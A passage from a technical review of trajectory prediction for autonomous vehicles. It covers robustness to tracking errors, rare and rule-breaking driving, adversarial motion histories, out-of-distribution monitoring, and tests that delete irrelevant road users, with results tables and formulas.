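| VIRAT, MART | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| VIRAT, SingularTrajectory | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The full method had the lowest error in every row, 10% to 46% below that of the Kalman filter. It also had the lowest errors on ETH/UCY, where the detections came from an adapted detector. Training on real tracker output worked worse than training with artificial noise, even though the same tracker supplied the test data. Da Silva Martins et al. warn that training on real tracker output can overfit a model to one tracker's peculiarities.

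The ranking of the predictors also changed with the training. With clean training, VISTA had the highest error of the three on Oxford and the lowest on VIRAT, but with the full method it had the highest on both. The study doesn't report errors on clean histories, so it cannot show whether a ranking on clean data would have predicted either of these rankings.

Most of VISTA's improvement on Oxford came from adding noise in training. Training with correlated noise, but with ordinary coordinates as input and output, reduced its error from 1.57 m to 0.72 m. Adding uncertainty to both input and output reduced it further to 0.64 m. Replacing the correlated noise with independent Gaussian noise gave an error of 0.92 m, which supports the concern that independent noise is a poor substitute for tracking errors. For MART, however, the errors with the two types of noise differed by only 0.02 m.

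The full method also made the forecasts less overconfident. After clean training, VISTA's regions on Oxford that should have contained 95% of the true positions contained only 26%. With the full method they contained 86%, but their average area grew from 0.84 to 8.03 m². MART's coverage rose from 83% to 98% while its regions became smaller.

These results come from pedestrians filmed by surveillance cameras, so they may not carry over to a moving car. The method also has no explicit way to handle missing observations or an identity switch that has already happened. After a switch, the tracker may assign high confidence to the wrong match, which would make the covariance small.

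Da Silva Martins et al. also compared their method with NATRA, the learned denoiser, which they reimplemented because its code is not public. On Oxford, the reimplementation had errors of 0.63 to 0.66 m, compared with 0.51 to 0.56 m for their full method. Da Silva Martins et al. did not run CaDeT, a causal predictor, because it assumes different sensors. None of the other studies described here tests a causal predictor on real tracker output either, so these studies provide no evidence that causal methods withstand these faults better.

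### Wrong links in SHARP

*SHARP*, the predictor that carries information from one short window of data to the next, uses the tracker's identities to match road users across windows. A mask marks the matched pairs, and the network gives them extra weight. The designers expect the network to recover from a broken track because each window lasts only one second.

On Argoverse 2, deleting 80% of the mask's links raised minADE from 0.63 to 0.65 m and minFDE from 1.19 to 1.22 m. Randomising 80% of the mask, which also linked unrelated road users, gave errors of 0.65 and 1.23 m.

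The paper describes the deleted links as simulated identity switches, but they are closer to a fragmented track, which loses its connection to the past. The randomised mask is closer to an identity switch. But in both tests the recorded positions within each window remain correct, and the network can use them to find the same car again. A real identity switch could join the positions of two cars within one window.

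The losses were small partly because the links contribute little in this setting. A version of SHARP without the mask had errors of 0.65 and 1.22 m, the same as with 80% of the links deleted. The mask helps more with longer histories, reducing minADE from 0.39 to 0.28 m with eight seconds of data, but the corruption test used only five seconds. Corrupted links could therefore do more harm when the car has tracked a road user for longer.

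### Separating upstream faults from a weak forecaster

If a forecast from real sensor data is wrong, the fault may lie in the perception software or in the forecaster. *OccStress*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, presents a benchmark that tests both. It covers occupancy forecasting, which represents the scene as a grid of small cubes, each either free or labelled with a class such as car or pedestrian. The forecaster predicts future grids from past and current ones. The grids do not identify individual objects, so the benchmark cannot test identity switches.

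The benchmark's upstream track corrupts camera images or lidar data, for example with fog or a failed camera. A perception model then estimates the grids from this data and passes them to the forecaster. The manual track bypasses the perception model and corrupts the true grids directly, for example by removing part of the scene.

The following scores for nuScenes are the average overlap between predicted and true cubes in percent, so higher is better.

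| Forecaster | True grids | Damaged true grids | Grids estimated from clean images | Grids estimated from damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenieDrive | 42.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 15.8 |
| I²-World | 39.8 | 36.2 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| COME | 34.5 | 31.9 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| DOME | 26.8 | 21.5 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| OccWorld | 17.2 | 15.7 | 10.2 | 8.5 |

GenieDrive's score drops by almost 27 points between the first column and the last. About 25 of those points are lost when estimated grids replace the true ones, as the third column shows, and damaging the images lowers the score by only another 2. Zheng and colleagues therefore compare each damaged result with the clean output of the same perception model, and name the quality of that output as a major bottleneck. Retraining the forecasters on estimated grids would show how much of the 25-point drop comes from unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

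The forecasters rank in the same order in all four columns, but on Waymo data their order depends on the input grids. When grids estimated from clean images replace the true grids, OccWorld rises from last of the five to third, and COME falls from third to last. None of the forecasters had been trained on Waymo data, so the new dataset may have contributed to the change.

The benchmark also varies when the damage occurs. Damaging only the current grid reduced scores by 17% to 23%, even though the older grids were clean. Damaging only the oldest grid that all the forecasters use reduced them by about 1% or less.

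### Networks without a separate tracker

End-to-end networks differ in how much of the conventional chain they keep. UniAD and ViP3D still track road users internally, so they can mistake one for another. MC-DeTra has no tracker. It takes several successive lidar scans and a map, and outputs a current bounding box and six possible paths for each vehicle. Peri and colleagues also avoid explicit tracking, using a network that detects objects at their future positions and then estimates where each one started.

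Without a separate tracker, the network cannot receive the wrong car's history, but it still has to infer motion from successive scans and could mix up the points of two cars close together. It can also miss vehicles or detect ones that are not there. Experimenters still have to match each forecast to a real road user before they can score it.

MC-DeTra also shows that past motion remains useful when no track exists. During training, an extra part of the network reconstructs each vehicle's past positions from the features used for its current box. Diuzhev and Yudin found that this improved forecasts for moving vehicles. They remove the extra part after training, so it does not slow the network down.

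They also penalised disagreement between a vehicle's heading and its predicted direction of travel. The penalty had little effect at a small weight and was harmful at a large one, though it might correct some wrong headings. It works mostly by turning the box towards the predicted motion, which would be a mistake for a vehicle like the pickup in Phoenix that was being towed backwards.

Results on missing maps from predictors given true tracks do not carry over directly to end-to-end networks. Removing the map hardly changed the mAPf of two such networks, UniAD (0.117 to 0.112) and ViP3D (0.034 to 0.033), while LaPred's fell from 0.760 to 0.239. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the end-to-end networks make little use of the map. LaPred without a map still scored higher than either network with a map, but it received true tracks.

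A fault test for end-to-end networks has to corrupt the sensor data, because there may be no motion history to corrupt. OccStress does this in its upstream track, and the same damaged images or lidar scans could be fed to a modular system. If a network outputs only the vehicle's own route, there are no forecasts to score, so experimenters have to measure how well the vehicle drives.

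## Rare, rule-breaking and erratic driving

Even with a perfect detector and tracker, a predictor would have to handle drivers who behave unlike those in its training data. Suppose the crosswalk has a traffic light, and the oncoming car approaches a red light at 14 m/s (31 mph). Nearly every driver in the training data stopped at red, so the predictor has learned to forecast a stop. But if the car is still travelling at 14 m/s when 10 m from the line, it would have to brake at 9.8 m/s² to stop in time, which is about the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. The history is accurate and shows that the car will probably run the light. If the predictor still forecasts a stop, the error comes from the learned pattern, and cleaning the history or filling its gaps would not help.

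Many predictors implicitly assume that drivers obey the law, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). Some have this assumption built into their design. For example, one predictor in *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) derives possible goals from the lanes on the map. It had no goal for a driver who made an illegal U-turn, or for one who cut across several lanes into oncoming traffic. A version that also had fixed goals, independent of the map, could anticipate these manoeuvres, but the paper shows this only in individual examples.

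### What counts as abnormal

A sudden lane change or an emergency stop is rare but can be lawful. Running a red light or driving the wrong way breaks a rule but may be easy to predict once it has begun. For example, a wrong-way driver will usually continue along the lane. The swerves of a drunk or drowsy driver may follow no pattern, in which case the best forecast is a wide range of paths. Researchers also use an optimiser to search for driving histories that make the predictor fail. These histories are used to measure worst-case error and need not resemble real driving.

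Software needs precise definitions to find such behaviour. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) automatically labels vehicles in generated traffic. A vehicle is driving the wrong way if its heading differs greatly from its lane's direction, and off-road if it is beyond the map boundary. A stop is abnormal if the vehicle brakes to a halt with no vehicle blocking it, no red light and no sharp turn ahead. Taken literally, this rule also covers a car that stops for a pedestrian at a crosswalk without a light.

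Many studies avoid such rules and look for the "long tail", the small share of scenes at the extreme end of some scale. Which scenes these are depends heavily on the scale. In *SAIL*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ranked the scenes in nuScenes by a baseline predictor's error, by collision risk and by how abruptly the vehicle moved, and compared the top 5% of each ranking. Their overlap scores imply that only about 3% of the riskiest scenes were also among the hardest to predict, less than the 5% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Of the most abrupt scenes, 9% were among the hardest and 11% among the riskiest. A predictor that improves on the hardest scenes may therefore be no better in the riskiest ones.

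### Rare and risky scenes in recorded traffic

The simplest test is to split a recorded dataset by driving behavior and compare the prediction errors. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023) grouped road users at junctions with traffic lights by whether they obeyed the light, ran a yellow or ran a red. The predictor's errors and estimated uncertainty were both higher for those who ran a light.

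Rao and colleagues divided nuScenes by type of movement. For Q-EANet, an existing predictor, the minFDE at 6 seconds was 0.89 m for normal driving, 1.15 m for abrupt braking and 1.64 m for abrupt lane changes. The error was 84% higher for abrupt lane changes than for normal driving, even though the drivers who changed lanes abruptly may not have broken any rule.

Selecting a subset of only the test data leaves similar scenes in the training data. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the riskiest 20% of about 170,000 Waymo scenes for testing and training only on the rest. Its risk score combines speed, acceleration, time to collision and other measures, and also covers conflicts that a driver avoided. To find these, the software extends a road user's path along its lane at constant speed, as if the driver were distracted, and checks whether that path would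 have conflicted with the others' recorded paths. Each road user is given the higher of its scores from the recorded drive and the hypothetical one.

The table compares MTR and an older predictor, A-VRNN, on ordinary scenes and on the risky ones. The collision rate is the average number of collisions between a predicted path and the paths other road users took.

| Predictor | Scenes | minADE | minFDE | Collision rate |
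|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | Ordinary | 0.72 m | 1.59 m | 0.044 |
| MTR | Risky | 0.74 m | 1.59 m | 0.100 |
| A-VRNN | Ordinary | 1.99 m | 5.26 m | 0.042 |
| A-VRNN | Risky | 2.13 m | 5.55 m | 0.099 |

MTR's distance errors hardly changed, but its collision rate more than doubled. An error of 1 m is more likely to make a predicted path overlap with another road user at a crowded junction than on an empty road. A simple test for overlapping paths gave even the recorded paths a collision rate of 0.017 in the risky scenes and 0.005 in the others.

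This rise may have come mainly from the risky scenes being harder, and little from their absence in training. Stoler and colleagues also trained MTR on randomly chosen scenes, including risky ones, and its collision rate on the remaining scenes was 0.061. About a fifth of those remaining scenes would have been risky. On the same mix, the MTR trained without risky scenes would have a collision rate of about 0.055, which is no worse. This estimate is rough because the published rates are averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

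### Staged violations

Recordings contain few wrong-way drivers, and staging one on a public road would be dangerous. In *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) replayed Argoverse scenes in a simulator and let a person steer one car with a keyboard. The other cars followed their recorded paths and could not react, which is realistic only if the abnormal driving begins too suddenly for anyone to respond.

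The benchmark has 80 normal and 80 abnormal scenes, each lasting 1.7 to 10.1 seconds. Human annotators labelled every time step. The 13 kinds of abnormal driving include driving against traffic, leaving the road, cancelling a turn halfway, staggering and tailgating. Some are abnormal only in relation to the map or other cars. A wrong-way driver, for instance, may follow a smooth path at a steady speed.

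Wiederer and colleagues tested whether software could detect abnormal driving. Their best detectors were autoencoders, networks that compress a record of past motion and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary Argoverse traffic should reconstruct unusual motion less accurately, so a large reconstruction error suggests abnormal driving. But at the setting that caught 95% of the abnormal time steps, even the best of the 11 detectors also flagged 76% of the normal ones, too many for a vehicle to brake at every alarm.

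Giving the autoencoders the neighbours and the map barely helped, although many of the anomalies depend on this context. The false-alarm rate was 78% when the autoencoders had only the car's own track. The networks probably learned to reconstruct tracks without learning which lane a car should be in.

The benchmark does not measure forecast error, but it could, because the person finished each drive, so the true future is known. Researchers could use its scenes to measure how far off a predictor trained on ordinary traffic is when it forecasts a wrong-way driver's path. The studies of risky or abrupt driving do not report this error.

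### Histories designed to defeat a predictor

An optimiser can search for the motion history that a predictor handles worst by repeatedly making small changes to a recorded one and keeping those that increase the forecast error most. Without limits, it may produce motion that no car could perform. At ten samples a second, moving a single position by 10 cm changes the apparent acceleration at that point by 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can provide. Researchers therefore limit speed and acceleration, or let the optimiser change the car's steering and braking and calculate the positions from those.

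*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) found that small, optimised changes to the input histories increased the prediction error by around 150%. Training on altered histories and smoothing the input reduced the error under attack by 28%. If both figures apply to the same predictor, its error would still be about 80% higher than on unaltered histories. *SA-Attack* (2024), which builds drivable paths that join smoothly onto the car's future path, increased the average displacement error by 120% and the final displacement error by 82%.

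Stricter realism can make the attacks much weaker. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) changes the car's control actions and constrains its future positions, so that the altered past remains consistent with what the car does next. This greatly reduced the distance errors the attacks could cause. The paper therefore recommends reporting the size of the change and whether a car could drive the altered path, along with the error. It also shows that, besides increasing distance errors, an attacker could make the predictor forecast a safe path for a car about to cause a collision.

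All these figures measure how badly a predictor can fail when someone searches for its weaknesses, so they do not show how much accuracy it loses with a drunk driver, who is not trying to fool it.

### Training on more rare cases

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a type of scene that makes up 0.1% of the data has little influence on the model. Engineers can give errors in rare or risky cases more weight. Stoler and colleagues used their risk score to set these weights and also gave the predictor a version of the score as an input. The two changes did not help MTR, whose collision rate in the risky scenes rose from 0.100 to 0.103.

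They then added a loss that trains the model to give a high probability to the predicted path that collides least with other road users' paths. With all three changes, the collision rate fell to 0.086, but minADE rose from 0.74 to 0.89 m. For A-VRNN, both measures improved. However, the loss trains the model to assume that people avoid collisions, which is wrong for the drivers who don't. In the San Francisco crash of October 2023, the forecasts that implied a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian were correct.

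Rao and colleagues use contrastive training so that rare scenes keep distinct features inside the network instead of blending in with common ones. During training, the software repeatedly sorts all scenes into five groups with similar features. For a scene with features $q$ and another scene $q^{+}$ from the same group, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(w\,q\cdot q^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot q_m/\tau)} .$$

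The product $q\cdot q^{+}$ measures how similar the two scenes' features are. The sum runs over scenes from other groups and $q$ itself, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when scenes in the same group become more alike and scenes in different groups become less alike. The weight $w$ is larger for pairs in the same group that still look different, so training concentrates on them. The network also learns to estimate each scene's difficulty, risk and abruptness.

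On the 1% of nuScenes samples that were hardest for a baseline, this method had a minFDE of 1.58 m at 2 seconds, 28.8% lower than the best earlier method's 2.22 m. The benefit was smaller when Rao and colleagues ranked the scenes for each predictor by its own errors. On its own worst 1%, with five paths, their predictor had a minFDE of 17.2 m, which was about seven times its average and 8% lower than the next best predictor's.

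Their comparison with Q-EANet also casts doubt on whether the gain is specific to rare driving. The table gives minFDE at 6 seconds.

| Movement | Q-EANet | Rao and colleagues | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.89 m | 0.78 m | 12% |
| Abrupt acceleration | 1.14 m | 1.01 m | 11% |
| Abrupt braking | 1.15 m | 1.08 m | 6% |
| Sharp turn | 1.37 m | 1.28 m | 7% |
| Abrupt lane change | 1.64 m | 1.41 m | 14% |

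The new predictor is more accurate than Q-EANet overall, but unusual movements degrade it almost as much. Its error is 81% higher for abrupt lane changes than for normal driving, compared with 84% higher for Q-EANet. The error fell about as much for abrupt lane changes as for normal driving, and less for braking or turns.

Engineers can also generate additional rare scenes. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) finds scenes where a predictor fails during training and uses a generative model to produce variations of them. This improved accuracy on rare and common scenes in tests with Waymo and Argoverse 2 data. But the method steers the generated traffic towards obeying the rules, so it is better suited to rare lawful manoeuvres than to violations.

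### Detecting a failing forecast

Engineers cannot collect every kind of strange driving in advance, so the vehicle also needs to detect when its forecasts have become unreliable. The predictor's own confidence may not help. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, point out that forecasts in unfamiliar traffic often still look plausible, and that the reported uncertainty does not rise when accuracy collapses. The 2023 junction study, by contrast, found higher uncertainty for drivers running a red light. It estimated uncertainty by training several copies of the predictor and comparing their forecasts.

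The vehicle can instead compare its earlier forecasts with what has happened since. A simple cumulative sum test adds up the errors that exceed an allowance $b$:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+e_t-b).$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest error, and the alarm goes off when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the usual error is 0.3 m, $b$ is 0.5 m and the threshold is 2 m. A single error of 1.5 m raises $W_t$ to 1 m, and it then falls by 0.2 m per step. If the error stays at 1.5 m, the alarm goes off at the third step.

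Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that prediction errors often alternate between a low and a high level as the traffic situation changes. A fixed threshold would cause false alarms in difficult but normal traffic, so their method adapts the threshold to the current level. It detected changes sooner and with fewer false alarms than the methods they compared it with. Their 2026 method also has mathematical guarantees on the detection delay and the false-alarm rate. But because any such test compares forecasts with outcomes, it can check a one-second forecast only a second later, when a car at 14 m/s has travelled 14 m.

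Detectors can also mistake measurement errors for strange driving. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) searches the NGSIM highway recordings for scenes with unusual prediction errors and sorts them into groups such as unstable following, sudden braking and abrupt lane changes. Position errors in NGSIM can look like repeated hard braking, so some of these anomalies may be measurement noise.

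### Falling back on simple physics

When a vehicle flags a forecast as unreliable, it needs another forecast to use instead. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) combine a neural network with the constant-velocity rule. A second network scores both forecasts, and the vehicle uses the one with the higher score. To train the second network, they save the first network's forecasts from every stage of its training, including the early stages when many are poor, and check whether the first network or the rule came closer to the actual motion.

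The combination had lower errors than either predictor alone when the team trained it on Waymo data and tested it on Argoverse, or the other way round, but they did not test it on abnormal driving. Constant velocity would predict the path of a car that runs a red light and drives straight on well, but not that of a driver who swerves. The scoring network may also fail to recognise such cases, because a half-trained network's mistakes in ordinary traffic differ from a fully trained network's mistakes with a wrong-way driver.

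A more cautious replacement is the reachable set, which covers everywhere the road user could go. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) switches to it when several copies of a predictor disagree too much. Engineers set the threshold using conformal prediction. They measure the disagreement in ordinary scenes held out of training and choose a threshold that only a chosen share of those scenes, say 5%, exceeds. In a demonstration, the system classified a pedestrian's hostile behaviour as unfamiliar and switched to the safer plan.

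This calibration limits false alarms in ordinary traffic but does not guarantee that the system will detect abnormal behaviour. If every copy has learned that drivers stop at red lights, they may all make the same wrong forecast for a driver who does not.

### The missing test of causal methods

Two searches of the preprint literature found no causal predictor tested on rule-breaking, erratic or impaired driving, though such a test may have appeared elsewhere. *C2INet* (2024), which presents its own causal predictor, describes earlier causal interventions in this field as attempts to improve performance across domains. Wang and colleagues claim robustness to abnormal driving but do not test it. They do report results from other locations, as does the paper on CRiTIC, another causal predictor.

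Testing a predictor in another city is a poor substitute for testing it on rule-breaking drivers, because most drivers there also obey the rules. If one driver in 1,000 runs a red light, and the predictor's final error is 30 m for that driver and 1 m for everyone else, the average error is about 1.03 m. The average therefore barely changes even when the predictor fails completely on drivers who run red lights.

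Moving to another city mainly changes road layouts, speeds and traffic density, while drivers still stop at red lights. Because this causal relation holds almost everywhere, training for invariance would encourage a predictor to rely on it. The relation fails when a driver runs a red light. A causal predictor could therefore do well in a new city but be even more certain than an ordinary one that a car about to run a red light will stop.

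A causal model could also predict red-light runners better if it had learned how speed and braking distance limit where a car can stop, because these limits hold whether or not the driver obeys the light. Researchers could test this by running the same network with and without its causal components on recordings of red-light runners, then comparing the prediction errors and the probability each version gave to the car driving through.

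## What happens when irrelevant road users are deleted

A predictor that has learned why cars stop should not change its forecast when a parked car 80 m away disappears from its input. Researchers can test this on existing recordings if they know which road users are irrelevant. Roelofs and colleagues collected human judgements of relevance for Waymo's validation scenes and released them as the CausalAgents benchmark.

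### Judging who matters

Labellers viewed each 20-second segment and marked every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence how a human drove Waymo's vehicle. The labels cover only influences on that vehicle, because the cameras show the scene from its position. The benchmark therefore tests forecasts of that vehicle's path.

Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any of them named it. Labellers were told to include doubtful cases. Deleting a relevant car could make the recorded path the wrong answer, while keeping an irrelevant one does little harm to the test. The labellers often disagreed, and 24% of the causal road users were named by only one of the five.

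Even under this generous rule, only 13% of the road users in an average scene were causal. They were on average 28 m from the autonomous vehicle, compared with 49 m for all road users. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than vehicles or pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this is because cyclists usually share the road with the autonomous vehicle, while many cars are parked and many pedestrians are on pavements.

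Labellers did not have to mark road users that affected Waymo's vehicle only indirectly. If the vehicle was behind a queue of five cars, they needed to mark only the car directly ahead, even though the vehicle could eventually have to slow down if the first car in the queue braked.

### Four deletion tests

Roelofs and colleagues deleted a road user by setting its valid flag to 0 throughout the scene, after checking that each predictor ignored samples with this flag. One test deletes all non-causal road users, and another deletes all causal ones. Because non-causal road users are far more numerous, a third test deletes a random sample of them equal in number to the causal ones. The last test deletes every road user that moved less than 0.1 m, mostly parked cars, and needs no human labels.

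The table gives the results for MultiPath++, which had a clean minADE of 0.376 m. All errors are averages over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds, for the best of six paths.

| Deleted road users | minADE after deletion | Per-scene absolute change | Scenes with a lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-causal | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (37.5%) | 43.0% |
| As many non-causal as causal | 0.378 m | 0.062 m (16.4%) | 49.6% |
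| All stationary | 0.387 m | 0.094 m (25.0%) | 51.0% |
| All causal | 0.425 m | 0.153 m (40.6%) | 42.7% |

Roelofs and colleagues tested six models, all versions of MultiPath++, SceneTransformer or Wayformer. Deleting all non-causal road users changed the per-scene error, up or down, by 25% to 38% of the clean error, but raised the mean error by only 2% to 8%.

For MultiPath++, the increases averaged 0.080 m over all scenes and the decreases averaged 0.061 m, so they largely cancelled out in the mean. The change was at most 0.1 m in most scenes, but it was more than 1 m in a few, and as much as 8 m in some.

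The error also fell in 43% of scenes when the causal road users were deleted, so chance probably explains many of the improvements, as in the benchmark by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues.

The predictors respond differently to causal and non-causal road users to some extent. Averaged over the six models, the per-scene change was 0.145 m after deleting the causal road users and 0.051 m after deleting the same number of non-causal ones. Forecasts also changed more at higher speeds, and usually less when the deleted road users were far away. SceneTransformer was an exception and could react strongly to distant deletions, perhaps because it places all road users in one global coordinate system.

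### Comparing the paths themselves

minADE measures distance from a single recorded path, although the driver may have had several reasonable options. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also compared the predicted paths before and after deletion. They drew each set of six paths on a grid of half-metre cells and calculated

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{cells covered both before and after}}{\text{cells covered before or after}} .$$

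If the original paths cover 200 cells, the new ones cover 220 and the two sets share 150, the overlap is 150/270, or 0.56. A value of 1 means the paths have kept their shape, and 0 means they share no cells. The measure doesn't account for speeds or probabilities. If the probability of driving through the crosswalk falls from 0.9 to 0.1 but the paths stay the same, the overlap is still 1.

The forecasts overlapped most when a few non-causal road users were deleted, and much less when either all causal or all non-causal ones were deleted. This agrees with the minADE results.

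A predictor can also pass such a test by responding little to any other road user. In another comparison of predicted paths, Wayformer's changed the least when non-causal road users were deleted, but also when causal ones were. Roelofs and colleagues take this to mean that Wayformer is less sensitive to deletion in general, so the result does not show that it selects the relevant road users.

### More data and fewer parked cars

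Training on more data made the forecasts more stable. Roelofs and colleagues used different shares of the training set to train a version of MultiPath++ that predicts all road users. Going from a tenth of the data to all of it reduced the clean minADE from 1.222 to 0.900 m and the per-scene change from 37.0% to 25.1% of the clean error. The rise in mean error did not shrink steadily, and was 7% with a tenth of the data, 3% with four fifths and 5% with all of it.

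They also tried deleting road users during training. In one version, each neighbour that the model is not required to predict in the benchmark had a 10% chance of being deleted. In the other, only stationary ones could be deleted. The table shows how the models then responded to the deletion of all non-causal road users.

| Training | Clean minADE | minADE after deletion | Per-scene absolute change |
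|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | 0.226 m (25.1%) |
| Dropping any such neighbour | 0.948 m | 0.988 m | 0.209 m (22.0%) |
| Dropping stationary ones | 0.819 m | 0.837 m | 0.183 m (22.3%) |

Dropping only stationary neighbours during training reduced the predictor's error both before and after deletion, compared with ordinary training. Dropping neighbours regardless of whether they were moving increased both errors, even though the two remedies look equally good on the last percentage. Stationary neighbours are less likely to be causal, so dropping only them probably removed less useful information.

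Training with the human labels brought a smaller gain. Roelofs and colleagues added about 30,000 labelled scenes to the training set, randomly deleted non-causal road users from them, and tested on the remaining labelled scenes. The clean error fell from 0.395 to 0.373 m, but the per-scene change fell only from 38.0% to 37.0%. This experiment used another version of MultiPath++, and most of its training scenes had no labels, so the smaller gain does not show that the labels are less useful than the simple rule about stationary road users.

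### Four explanations

Roelofs and colleagues offer four explanations for the unstable forecasts, supported partly by scenes they inspected.

The predictor may have overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in the training data. In one scene, MultiPath++ was tested after 210,000 training steps and again after a million, when its validation error was already rising. With the non-causal road users deleted, the overtrained model predicted an unnecessary slowdown even though the road was emptier.

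Deleting all non-causal road users removes 87% of the road users in an average scene, and predictions may change because scenes this empty were rare in training. This would explain why larger deletions cause larger changes and why dropping road users in training helps. It would also mean that a predictor can fail the test without having learned a false link between a particular parked car and the vehicle's path.

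The predictor may also use other road users, instead of the map, to infer where the road runs. After one deletion, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Relying on parked cars this way is a weakness when they disappear, but it might help when the map is missing or wrong.

Finally, the predictor outputs only six paths, and training leads it to use them for the manoeuvres that most reduce its error. Deleting road users can change which manoeuvres the six paths cover. The predictor may then output several paths that go straight on at different speeds and none that turns right, which produces a large error if the vehicle turned right.

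A newer benchmark shows that the effect of deleting road users is hard to separate from the effect of testing on different scenes. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used the same labels but set aside the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal road users. They trained predictors on the other scenes, then tested them on the scenes they had set aside, with the non-causal road users deleted. The mean minADE of four predictors was 23% to 35% higher than on ordinary validation scenes, far more than the 2% to 8% increase in the original study.

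But a fifth model, which receives neither neighbours nor a map, also had a 6% rise in minADE and a 12% rise in minFDE. Deleting road users cannot change this model's input, so the test scenes must be harder even without deletion. Errors on the crowded scenes before deletion would show how much of the rise comes from the missing road users, but Navarro and colleagues do not report them.

### Which neighbours help the forecast

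Deleting whole groups does not show what each neighbour contributes. Jost and colleagues estimated this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. Suppose a predictor forecasts the oncoming car's path with different neighbours in its input:

| Neighbours in the input | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m |
| Pedestrian | 1.4 m |
| Parked car | 2.1 m |
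| Both | 1.6 m |

Adding the pedestrian reduces the error by 0.6 m before the parked car is added and by 0.5 m afterwards. The pedestrian's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.55 m. The parked car raises the error by 0.1 m if it is added first and by 0.2 m if it is added second, so its value is +0.15 m. The two values sum to −0.40 m, the difference between the error with both neighbours and with none. Including the pedestrian therefore helps the prediction, while including the parked car harms it.

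With more neighbours, the method averages over every order in which they could enter the scene:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

Here $N$ is the set of all neighbours, $S$ is a group of neighbours without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the error when the predictor receives only that group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With 24 neighbours there are almost 17 million possible groups, so Jost and colleagues sampled orders at random. They used negative log-likelihood as the error $v$, then measured minADE with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones and with none.

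| Predictor | Dataset | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-EANet | nuScenes | 1.053 m | 0.961 m | 1.116 m |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 m | 0.882 m | 1.024 m |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 m | 0.695 m | 0.893 m |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 m | 0.667 m | 0.841 m |
| BeTop | Waymo, pairs of vehicles | 0.988 m | 0.912 m | 1.221 m |

Jost and colleagues conclude that many neighbours make forecasts worse and often cancel out the benefit of the few that help. The nuScenes results fit this description. Q-EANet's error is 0.063 m lower with all neighbours than with none, and would be another 0.092 m lower with only the helpful ones. For MTR, the corresponding figures are 0.193 m and 0.005 m, and the second is much smaller than the variation between training runs. BeTop falls between these two models.

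A vehicle could not achieve the errors in the "only helpful" column, because identifying the helpful neighbours requires knowing the true future path. Some neighbours will also appear helpful by luck. Even if every neighbour moved the forecast in a random direction, keeping only those that happened to move it closer to the truth would reduce the error.

The errors without neighbours may be too high because these predictors were trained on scenes with neighbours. An empty scene is unlike their training data, as in the test by Roelofs and colleagues. A predictor trained without neighbours might have lower errors.

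Jost and colleagues trained Q-EANet five times from different random starting points to test whether the helpful neighbours reflect something real about traffic. Each trained model gave consistent results when they repeated its forecasts, but the neighbours that helped differed from model to model. Agreement across the five models was close to chance. If a coin toss had determined whether each neighbour helped each model, all five results would have matched for about 6% of neighbours.

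This disagreement is the study's strongest evidence that the influence of neighbours is partly accidental, since models that had found the same causes should agree about which neighbours help. But the comparison counts only whether a neighbour helped or harmed the prediction, not by how much. The models could disagree about many neighbours that have almost no influence and still agree about an important one, such as a pedestrian on a crosswalk.

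The human labels give a mixed picture. For MTR, causal road users were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and non-causal ones matched chance. Yet deleting the causal road users changed MTR's error by 61.7% per scene on average, compared with 12.7% for the non-causal ones. For EDA, the figures were 72.7% and 17.0%. Both predictors therefore respond far more to relevant road users, even if the response does not always improve the forecast. (An information bottleneck that Jost and colleagues added to filter neighbour data reduced all four figures somewhat.)

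### The objection to the labels and the test

Liu, Rahimi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that the benchmark greatly exaggerates the problem, and they make two criticisms of it. A later conference version, by Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, presents the same work in milder terms.

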